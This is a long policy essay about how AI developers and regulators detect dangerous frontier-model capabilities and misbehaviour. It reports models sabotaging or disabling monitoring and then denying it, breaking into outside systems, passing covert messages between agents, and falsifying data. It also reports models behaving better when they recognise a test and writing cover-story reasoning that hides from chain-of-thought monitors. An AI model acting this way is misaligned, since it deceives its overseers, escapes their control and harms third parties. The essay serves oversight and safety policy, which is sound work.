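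A perfect score on a clean test still shows that the model is at least that good, so the developer will see the model cross any capability threshold below the test's ceiling. If the threshold is higher, the developer has to rely on judgement, which is roughly the position OpenAI was in last summer.

### How "cannot rule out" became the usual finding

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It had concluded this the night before, from a few days of test results and expert opinions.

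Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working attacks on them. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. The first condition includes no number for "many" and no standard for "hardened". If a model breaks into one well-protected browser and one well-protected operating system, as Astra did for OpenAI's expert testers, reasonable people could disagree about whether it meets that condition, and repeating the test wouldn't settle the disagreement.

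The framework's wording partly reflects its age. Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that most of the framework dates from 2023, when many of its concerns were theoretical, and that OpenAI is now rewriting it.

Better wording would help, but it wouldn't remove the main difficulty, which is that a model's failure on a test is weaker evidence than its success. A model that carries out an attack has the ability to do so, but one that fails may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor tools, too little time or the wrong instructions. A developer can therefore confirm that a model has crossed a threshold much more easily than it can confirm that the model hasn't. As models approach a threshold, there is a long period when the developer can truthfully say only that it cannot rule out that they have crossed it.

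Developers have repeatedly taken precautions before they knew whether a model was dangerous. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not clearly rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. Two months later, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology without definite evidence that it was. OpenAI was uncertain about Astra for 25 days before concluding on 1 September, after more tests, that the model met the Critical threshold.

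The phrase is useful because it puts the burden of proof on safety, as the biologists did before Asilomar and as NASA failed to do before the Challenger launch. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra in August based only on a suspicion, which turned out to be correct. But a finding that applies to every strong new model doesn't distinguish between them. Staff also can't tell from it what evidence would settle the matter, so the decision depends on how cautious the people in charge feel.

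Some questions allow a more exact answer. If a model passes n independent trials without a failure, a standard rule of thumb is that we can be 95% confident its true failure rate is below about 3/n. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task and checked whether it falsified data. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. In another 20,000 runs, the instructions explained the harm that false data would do, and Astra falsified nothing. By the rule of thumb, its failure rate under those instructions is below about 0.015%. That could still mean up to 150 failures in a million such tasks, but a developer could base a threshold on a bound like this.

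The bound holds only if the model behaves in real use as it does in the test.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In earlier work by Apollo Research and OpenAI, one model's rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental run. Apollo later found it in 41.1% of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort and 50.6% at the highest setting. The older GPT-5.5 reached 27.7% at high effort. Newer models do seem to show evaluation awareness more often, though the 20.6% and 50.6% figures aren't directly comparable because the tests differed.

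These figures may understate how often models suspect a test, because they count only the cases in which a model writes its suspicion down.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the tasks it takes to be real and in none it takes to be tests. If it recognises 10% of tests, the developer measures a misbehaviour rate of 1.8%. If it recognises half, the measured rate is 1%, and if it recognises 95%, the rate is 0.1%. The measured rate falls eighteenfold between the first case and the last, although the model behaves the same in real use.

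Nobody has shown that Astra behaves like this, and some evidence suggests that it mostly doesn't. In OpenAI's simulation of past coding tasks, Astra received 53% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. The reduction was about 57% when OpenAI left out every case in which either model had voiced a suspicion, so voiced suspicion doesn't explain the improvement, though suspicion that the models didn't voice still could. Apollo, which had three days with the model, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests were not substantial evidence either way, given how often Astra recognised the tests.

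Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. In simulated cybersecurity exercises run by the British government's AI Security Institute, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs. When the institute stated the limits more explicitly, the number fell to 2 in 500. Astra often considered whether the setting was a simulation, so it may have attacked only because it thought nothing was real. That would still be a risk outside tests, because models can misjudge what is real. The institute notes that models from other developers had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before breaking rules in real incidents.

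Testers can respond by making tests harder to tell from real work. OpenAI had another model compare its simulated coding sessions with the originals and pick the real one. The judge chose the simulation 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Even so, Astra showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the simulated tasks. A tester can also rewind a conversation when the model becomes suspicious and try a different approach, but the model may still have had suspicions that it didn't voice in the resulting transcripts.

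Tests that a developer bases on its last mistake can also miss new problems. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI built an evaluation around similar temptations. GPT-5.6 Sol gave in to them in 56% of runs and Astra in none. This is good evidence that OpenAI has reduced that behaviour, but much weaker evidence about temptations nobody has thought of. On 9 September, OpenAI revised the system card to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

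### Less reasoning to read

Even if tests can mislead, a developer can still read what the model writes while it works, which is why the dispute over Astra's hidden reasoning mattered so much. OpenAI's own measurements gave the critics some support. The system card reports a "substantial decrease" in how much a monitor can learn from Astra's chain of thought.

OpenAI measures this by having a second model, the monitor, answer questions about what Astra did. For instance, testers add a hint to a problem, and the monitor has to determine from the chain of thought whether the hint changed Astra's answer. The score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero. One that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

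Astra scored below GPT-5.6 Sol for most lengths of reasoning, mainly because it writes less and sometimes writes nothing. When it wrote at length, most of the gap closed. The gap remained in a few tests because the added information shifted Astra's answers while its written reasoning gave some other plausible justification. A monitor reading that reasoning may not find the reason the model acted on.

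Astra can also do much more without writing out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* applies METR's kind of measurement to tasks that the model must answer with no chain of thought. It puts Astra's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes of human work, with a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour because this set of tasks is nearly too easy as well. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had expected such horizons to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes around the end of the decade. Within a few months, that forecast was off by years. A model could do a fair amount of harm with the equivalent of half an hour of a person's work, and a monitor that relies on the chain of thought would have nothing to read.

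OpenAI also tested how well models can shape their reasoning on request, for example by avoiding certain words. With chains of thought of about a thousand tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), GPT-5.5 managed this 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. In one case, a user asked Astra a factual question and told it to think about something else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and dust in the air, then answered correctly.

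OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that its worrying results come largely from tests in which the company told Astra to evade monitoring. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated text, so if a task is hard enough to require written reasoning, that reasoning is still visible. Monitors that see a model's actions as well as its writing are harder to fool. When Astra tried to sabotage a copy of OpenAI's systems in a test, it almost never got past a specialised monitor that could see everything. But it had some success against OpenAI's everyday monitoring, which sometimes failed to rate the sabotage as urgent enough to page the security team.

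Astra gets fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, 34 compared with 73, and most of that improvement is probably real. For worse monitoring to explain the whole drop, the monitor would have to miss more than half of the misbehaviour by Astra that it would have caught in Sol. That seems like too much, because the most destructive acts are visible in what the model does, and when OpenAI's monitors saw only the models' actions, they judged Astra better than Sol. But the monitoring OpenAI uses to measure its models' conduct becomes less reliable as the models improve.

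Critics had blamed recurrent depth, the method that takes part of Astra's reasoning out of natural language. OpenAI says it is quite confident that changes to the model's design did not cause the increase in control over written reasoning, which grew during the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. If so, limiting recurrent depth will not be enough to keep reasoning readable. The experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) were less worried about Astra than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, pointed out that other companies might take the method further even if OpenAI didn't.

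Anonymous sources have told Mills that the most advanced unreleased models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a cover story. Outsiders can't check this claim, but OpenAI's published warning is serious even if the claim is false. OpenAI expects that if the next generations of models decline as much as Astra did, it will soon be much less confident that its current monitoring can detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

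### Who found out, and when

The incidents of 2026 show how these methods worked outside the test suite. All but one of the rows below concern models acting on other organisations' systems without permission:

| Incident | When it happened | Who detected or disclosed it | When the developer knew | When others knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's part on 21 July |
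| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | The developer | August | 10 September (Australian government) |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | Anthropic | By 30 July | 30 July |
| Three companies (Google's Gemini) | May | Google, after a newspaper's inquiry | By September | September |
| Canadian government website (developer unconfirmed) | 28 May and 9 June | Transluce, an outside research group | Unconfirmed | 28 September |
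| False tip to Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | 18 July | Anthropic | By 9 October | 9 October |
| Disabled monitoring (OpenAI) | 3 and 6 October | OpenAI | October | October |

The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the Canadian and Philadelphia dates. The Canadian attempts appear to have failed. Transluce could not confidently link them to OpenAI, which was still reviewing the findings. The police website marked the false tip as spam.

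Except in the Hugging Face and October cases, outsiders waited about 12 weeks to four months to learn what had happened. The Australian government heard 84 days after the event, and the developer already knew for part of that time. For the incidents that Anthropic and Google disclosed, the public dates show only the latest day the company could have found out. In some of those cases, the company may therefore have noticed promptly but been slow to disclose.

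In the best-documented case, the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI was slow to notice the danger. Its technical report on the incident describes several chances to notice it before the attack. By about 26 May, an internal team had seen agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation, but the staff on call advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. A second alert, on 5 July, led responders to discover that agents had taken control of an internal server. They shut the server down, made some fixes, and let the evaluations resume on 7 July, four days before the attack began. When they resumed, the leaders responsible for handling incidents still didn't know that the agents were communicating, or why it mattered.

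In May, some OpenAI employees had noticed this danger, but the finding had not reached anyone who could stop the work. In that sense, the company had not noticed it. OpenAI now accepts that early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

OpenAI was also partly lucky to find out when it did. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. The alert that started OpenAI's investigation came two days later and concerned activity inside its own systems that had played no part in the attack. Staff then found Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files, asked Hugging Face about them, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in. By then Hugging Face had found an OpenAI address in its own records, so it might have made the connection without help. Fortune (2026) reported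 that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to look only at 7 to 13 July, so these outside reviewers did not examine the warnings of May and June.

One reason for optimism is that the developers did find out, usually within a few months, and that one discovery led to others. Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins by their own models in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). CyberScoop reported that OpenAI also changed its procedures so that staff will get an alert within 30 minutes of a problem, and work will pause automatically if nobody resolves it.

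The October cases were an early trial of the new system, with mixed results. In two coding tasks, OpenAI's agents disabled or disrupted tools that monitor for misbehaviour, and one of them then denied it. OpenAI found both cases and published them within weeks, much faster than in the summer. But it had not ranked either as top priority, so nothing stopped the agents automatically, according to Yeniçağ's *OpenAI’ın yapay zekâ modelleri, iki vakada güvenlik sistemlerini devre dışı bıraktı*. TV3's *DI agentai išjungė saugumo stebėseną* reported that OpenAI also found agents had started some software with monitoring switched off, two months after the company had announced monitoring across all such uses of Astra. OpenAI still can't say whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or had some tendency to avoid oversight, so it has noticed the behaviour but doesn't yet know whether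 it is a sign of danger.

Developers seem to be much better at noticing a model's abilities than its actual behavior. OpenAI identified Astra's hacking ability within days of testing it and about four weeks before release, using evaluations designed to test that ability. Nobody had designed a test for agents passing notes to each other, and OpenAI took almost eight weeks after first seeing this behavior to understand what it had led to.

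The delays in the table probably understate the problem, because the table omits incidents that nobody has found. Transluce's discovery suggests that old server logs still contained some of these in September. For the same reason, a fall in reports of misbehaviour in 2027 would be hard to interpret. It could mean that models behaved better or that they left less for a monitor to read.

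## Would anyone outside the company find out?

Hugging Face discovered the July attack because the agents had broken into its computers, and Transluce found the old traces because someone's agents had tried to get into a public website. A model that only helps with its developer's research leaves no such traces on other organizations' servers.

When a company releases a model, customers complain about it, researchers probe it and rivals compare it with their own. Internal deployment produces none of these signals, as Kwon and Casper point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), so outsiders learn only what the company chooses to disclose. Testing the public version of a model doesn't help much, because the internal one may be quite different. For their own research, developers often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and they may let a model do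 things a customer's chatbot can't, such as rewrite experimental code or start training runs.

Companies also have legitimate reasons for silence, so outsiders may not be able to tell from a company's silence whether it has something to hide. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that details about internal models could reveal a new training run to competitors long before release. A description of the company's safeguards could help people or a misaligned model evade them.

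### What could happen unseen

Writing about internal deployment for Apollo Research in April 2025, Stix and colleagues expected companies to have less and less reason to release their best models. If a model speeds up the leading company's research, that company pulls further ahead, and it may gain more by keeping the model to itself than by selling access.

They worried about scheming models, which covertly pursue their own goals while doing the company's research, and also about hidden power. AI systems could improve AI so quickly that a company gains enormous economic and political power before any government notices, which could disrupt democratic institutions.

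Better monitoring inside the company would help detect the scheming model, since the company's leaders would be among its victims and would want to know. It would do very little about hidden power, because the leaders would be gaining that power themselves, and they decide what the public hears.

Stix and colleagues make five proposals to companies. Safety frameworks should explicitly cover internal use and include tests for scheming before a model starts work. Companies should also set rules about which staff may use the most capable models and for what. A new board and a new team would supervise internal deployment and enforce those rules. Before putting a model to use, the company would tell selected staff and government agencies what the model can do and how it is controlled. It would also draw up emergency plans with governments.

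Only the last two would inform anyone outside the company. Stix and colleagues suggest that a government could make them attractive by offering access to energy and better security in return for information. That might well work, but it would also give the government a stake in the project's success.

### Three gaps in the rules

Stix and colleagues also examined more than 20 laws and proposals and found that most could be read to cover internal use, even where they refer only to "deploying" a model. Kwon and Casper examined four of the newest more closely and were less reassured, identifying three gaps.

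The first is scope ambiguity, meaning that it is unclear when the rules start to apply. In California and New York, a developer must review its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it "extensively internally", but neither state defines "extensively". The EU's AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, which probably includes internal deployment, though important boundaries remain untested. A bill in the US Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would forbid companies to deploy a model that breaks the bill's rules. But it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, so the ban wouldn't cover a model used only internally.

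The second is static compliance. Regulators borrowed the idea of a fixed product that a company assesses once and then sells, but an internal model may change every day. Kwon and Casper give the example of a company that assesses a system in January, then spends February training it further and connecting it to more tools. By March the system may be far more capable, but the company need not disclose anything early if each change counts as minor under its own criteria.

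Suppose a company has to report any update that raises a model's research score by more than 5%, and it makes one update a week that raises the score by 2%. It would not have to report any of these updates, yet after 12 weeks the model's score would be about 27% higher (1.02¹² ≈ 1.27). If the company instead had to compare each version with the last one it had reported, it would have to report in the third week, when the total gain reaches about 6%. This rule is easy to write, but it works only if the score measures the right thing. In the hypothetical case of the research model with unreadable reasoning, the score went up while the company lost its ability to follow the model's reasoning.

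The third gap is information asymmetry. Under the congressional bill, officials could ask a developer for its code, training data and the model itself, but they would first have to know which companies have a model worth asking about, which is the information they are trying to get. New York partly solves this by making large developers register every two years. Officials will know from the register which companies to watch, but not which models those companies are running.

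### What the law requires

For a model that a developer has not released, the main duties are these:

| Law | What the developer must report | To whom | When | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Every quarter | $1 million per violation |
| | Critical safety incidents | The same office | Within 15 days | The same |
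| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Summaries like California's | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Every quarter | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| | Critical safety incidents | The same office | Within 72 hours | The same |
| EU, AI Act and its code of practice | Its safety framework, and serious incidents at any stage of a model's life | The EU's AI Office | Incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

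Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury.

The quarterly summaries are the only regular information any of these officials will get about how a company uses its unreleased models, and they contain little detail. A developer summarizes its own assessment without including the test results or logs behind it, and Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in either state for checking that the summary is accurate. In Europe, a developer has to provide a detailed report on a model's abilities only when it puts the model on the market. Until then, regulators mostly have a general description of the company's procedures.

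The incident rules set stricter deadlines, but these start only after something has gone wrong, and the definitions leave out a lot. In California, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls can also count, if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophe has become materially more likely. A break-in that hurts nobody, such as the one at Hugging Face, doesn't clearly qualify.

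For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, California's $1 million fine equals about 26 minutes of revenue, while the European fine of 3% of turnover would be $600 million. A company that feared only the fine would have a much stronger reason to be honest with European regulators than with California's, although the European rules require less information about models kept inside the company.

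### What developers could safely disclose

Charnock and colleagues try to specify what a useful report would contain. They begin by widening the definition to include any model that does privileged work, such as writing training data for its successor or running safety tests on that successor. Earlier writers counted only models that a company keeps to itself, but a model that the public can also use may be doing the same work.

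Their questions cover a model's capabilities, its uses, the safeguards around it and the rules for staff. Several are much more pointed than anything in the laws. They ask what share of the company's computing power for running models goes to internally deployed ones, whether those models typically work without human direction for seconds or for days, how many changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether the company has tried to make the model fool its monitors. They also ask how the model scores on tests of whether its written reasoning can be monitored, and a truthful answer would have exposed the problem with the hypothetical research model.

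Charnock and colleagues propose that companies give the public general summaries, such as the kinds of work that models do. Companies would give regulators and trusted outside reviewers the sensitive details in confidence, including exact amounts of computing power and where in the training process a model is used. A company could tell regulators at once how an internal model relates to its public ones, and tell everyone else after a short delay. It would report scores on a few standard tests with every major update or every 90 days, whichever came first.

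They admit that some disclosures could do harm. If a company announced that it had moved much of its computing power to internal research, rivals might feel they had to do the same. Emery-Xu and colleagues found the same problem in their race model, where revealing capabilities makes close competitors cut back on safety. Confidential reports to regulators are a sensible way around this. The proposed test scores have a more basic weakness, because the most capable models may already score near the maximum.

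Charnock and colleagues are probably right that companies could disclose far more without losing trade secrets, because some already have. Anthropic published detailed results for its Mythos model before releasing it, and reported that its staff felt on average four times as productive with an early version. But both disclosures were flattering, and a company has less reason to volunteer that nobody reviews its models' changes to the training process. A regulator reading a summary couldn't tell if the summary left that out.

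Somebody therefore has to check whether a company's safeguards work. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Without his test, staff could have honestly reported in a quarterly summary that the system was working.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). They would verify that the company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments, report incidents, and help judge the company's training methods and finished models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same.

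Amodei's precedent is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. Kwon and Casper draw a similar comparison with nuclear plants, whose resident inspectors can see monitoring data as it arrives. Someone on site can see how the place normally runs, not just the files the company has prepared. But a bank supervisor works for an agency that can demand documents and punish a bank for withholding them, while an evaluator at an AI company is there by the company's invitation and has no such powers. Amodei seems to accept that voluntary access isn't enough in the long run, since his second essay, in November, included embedded evaluators among the principles he wants in legislation.

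Anthropic has gone furthest. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR staff in October received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools, broadly comparable to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of model design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Anthropic has encouraged its employees to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues.

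Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic had earlier named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays for Accenture's work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

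On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four placements. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists their questions, which include whether training gives models a reason to subvert oversight, whether models have done so during internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for success. Transluce will examine how good OpenAI's own alignment tests are. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training, and will publish some of what it learns.

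thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. He welcomes the programme as a whole but notices that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the first task on Amodei's list.

### Who decides what the evaluators see?

OpenAI's terms are much tighter than Anthropic's. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce's staff have access for six weeks from early December. OpenAI must approve each staff member and decides whether to grant requests for more access. It can also ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish anything about models that exist only inside the company.

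Apollo's team can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told the station that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Access to those messages matters because OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs in May that never reached the people in charge, and an outsider would be most likely to find such signs in staff conversations. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

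Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) treats these conditions as disqualifying, which seems too harsh. (Mother Jones' parent company has sued OpenAI, so the magazine isn't a neutral party.) Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say when OpenAI declined to confirm. If OpenAI refuses many requests, readers will at least know which areas to be suspicious about.

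The ban on publishing anything about internal-only models is harder to excuse, since outsiders can't test those models for themselves. Transluce's complete findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That could do a lot of good, because the committee may hear things that staff never reported to it, but it improves the company's chance of noticing a danger rather than outsiders' chance. Outsiders have found out only when the news reaches an official, a court or a public that can put pressure on the company, so an evaluator who isn't allowed to tell them doesn't count.

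Evaluators also depend on the company informally, because they want to be invited back. Transluce and OpenAI intend to hold a larger assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details, so Transluce will probably be negotiating for better access while it decides how critical to be about the pilot. Nothing suggests that Transluce will soften its criticism, but it has a reason to do so that bank supervisors don't have, since they don't need a bank's invitation to return.

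OpenAI's concern about security is fair. Each outsider with a company laptop gives spies another target, and METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public AI models. But Anthropic accepted the same danger, so security alone doesn't explain why OpenAI's terms are so much narrower.

Even with complete access, outside reviewers would have too much to read. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," the security consultant Jacob Krell said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, noting that large banks get whole teams of examiners who draw on decades of practice. The three researchers who conducted the outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total, and so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said that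 the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones. If companies produce more and more of their research with AI, the amount to check will grow much faster than the number of people who can check it.

### Does secrecy fail anyway?

An optimist could reply that AI companies are bad at keeping secrets. Before Astra came out, the press learned that its reasoning was less visible, and the press has also learned of fears among staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. People also move between organizations. Mikita Balesni co-wrote Apollo's paper on internal deployment, later worked at OpenAI, and after leaving, described publicly how outside auditors had been haggling with the company over small improvements in access.

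Companies reveal a lot about their own progress because investors, customers and recruits like to hear about it. Anthropic, for example, announced Mythos's large jump in hacking ability while the model was still private. To hide a breakthrough completely, a company would have to give up the praise and money that come with announcing it.

No one can hide a large data centre either, because it needs land, permits and a huge supply of electricity. Outsiders can use these to estimate how much computing a company can do, but they can't see what the computing is for. A developer could move half its chips from serving customers to internal research without any change visible in satellite images or to a power company, which is why Charnock and colleagues ask for the share of computing used for internal research.

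Older secrets suggest that a leak may also reach the wrong people. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and guessed that the work had become secret. Spies at Los Alamos later gave the Soviet government details of the Manhattan Project. Harry Truman, who would decide how to use the bomb, learned the details after the Soviets did, and only once he had become president. If a method for training dangerous models leaked in the same way, it would speed up the race without improving oversight. Outsiders also failed for two decades to prove that the large Soviet biological weapons programme existed, though its staff had far more to fear from talking than an engineer in San Francisco does.

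Leaks about AI have been frequent, but they may come too late. The Australian government heard about the attempt on its Medicare portal after 84 days. That delay is tolerable if models improve slowly. But if staff really did work four times as fast with the help of an internal model, they would do in 84 days what used to take about eleven months. Progress would speed up by less than that, since researchers also have to wait for computing power and for experiments to finish, but the same delay becomes more serious as models do more of the research.

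Leaks also tend to lack detail. An official who wants to intervene needs to know which model is dangerous, what it can do and what the company is using it for. Outsiders couldn't begin to judge the first reports about Astra's reasoning until OpenAI published its measurements.

California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack shows how long it can take outsiders to learn what happened, even when the facts are unusually public. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, four months after the attack. One of the two models in the test had never been released, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, and Bonta called the attack one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI had already published a technical report, and outside researchers had published their own. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face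 Hack* (2026) reported that Bonta still claimed OpenAI's lack of transparency left the extent of its violations and the risk of future harm unknown. He has an interest in saying so, and OpenAI calls its effort since the attack "extensive and transparent". But he had a victim, a confession and several reports to work from, far more than anyone would have about a model that had done nothing visible outside the company.

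Leaks are most useful when regulators can demand evidence. A regulator who may request documents but doesn't know what exists could learn from a newspaper what to ask for, which would solve the circular problem that Kwon and Casper describe. European officials have some power of this kind. In California and New York, where the new laws provide only for summaries, officials might have to go to court first.

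The hypothetical research model would be hard to discover by any of these methods, because it attacks nobody, has no customers and runs in a data centre that looks the same as before. At Anthropic, METR's team might well hear about it and could publish a warning. At OpenAI, Transluce might examine it but be unable to tell the public. At other companies, outsiders would depend on a worried employee or a candid quarterly summary. The invented calculation used a one-in-two chance that outsiders would learn in time, which looks too high for this model.

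## Would a company that knew hold back?

Leading developers once promised in writing to hold back. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. Its if-then commitments each tied a capability threshold to particular safeguards, and Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its models became too capable for those safeguards. OpenAI's first framework, published three months later, ruled out further development of any model that still posed a Critical risk with its safeguards in place. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies pledged "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they would set themselves.

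A company makes an if-then commitment before it has a valuable model, when it would lose nothing by stopping. The commitment also lets rivals predict what the company will do, which matters a great deal if Katzke and Futerman are right that each side races mainly because it fears the other will.

OpenAI weakened its commitment in April 2025, writing that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It attached conditions, including that it would first satisfy itself that the change didn't meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and would announce the change publicly. The clause turns the excuse about careless rivals into company policy. It makes some sense for misuse, since a criminal who can already get help from one model gains little from a second, but much less for loss of control, because a second model that nobody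 can control adds a danger of its own.

Anthropic went further in February 2026 and dropped its pledge to pause. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said that promising to stop alone made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Under the new policy, Anthropic will still "delay AI development and deployment as needed" if, by its own judgment, it has a significant lead. This is close to the result that Armstrong and colleagues derived, in which the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. Such a policy gives the least protection in a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

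Anthropic unilaterally delayed training nine months after dropping the promise, so it was still willing to stop in some cases. But rivals can't plan around a company that stops only when it chooses to.

### What stopped in 2026

Companies sometimes held back before they had a written policy. In an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, Amodei said that Anthropic delayed the first version of Claude by about six months because the company wasn't sure how safe the model was.

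The table below lists the main cases from 2026. It refers to pre-training, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text, and reinforcement learning (RL), a later stage of training.

| When | What the company found | What stopped | For how long | What it gave up | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview was much better at hacking | General release; selected organisations got access | About two months, until the related Claude Fable 5 | Sales | OpenAI kept releasing models |
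| July | An OpenAI model built for long tasks took actions nobody had authorised | Internal use | Unclear; limited access was back by 22 July | Research time | No known response |
| July–August | OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face | RL training of models meant for release, some internal use, and the largest planned RL run | Two weeks for the training; until 28 August for the largest run | Research time | Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins of their own |
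| August–September | Astra might have reached Critical in cybersecurity, and then had | Release, until OpenAI had tightened its controls | Rated Critical on 1 September, on sale to selected customers from 3 September | Some weeks of sales | Anthropic kept updating its top models |
| September | An OpenAI agent in training had reached the internet | RL training and internal use of the most capable models | 11 days | Research time | Anthropic kept updating its top models |
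| September | GPT-6.1 Astra didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits | Public release | Open-ended | A launch planned for October | Anthropic kept updating its top models |
| November | Nothing new; Anthropic raised its own standard | Pre-training of the next model, and general release of new advanced models | At least six weeks, from November to January | "Costly delays", in Amodei's words | OpenAI called for common limits the same day |

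In none of these cases did two leading developers agree to stop together.

Astra looks like the clearest example of a company that knew of the danger and went ahead. OpenAI's 2025 framework required it to "halt further development" of a Critical model only until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI spent August strengthening its controls, sold a public version that refuses advanced hacking requests, and restricted the full abilities to a small group of testers, so it did more work than the two days between rating and release suggest. Still, in 2023 the same threshold would have required OpenAI to show that it had reduced the risk below Critical. Now it served mainly as a list of tasks to finish before launch, and OpenAI decided when they were finished.

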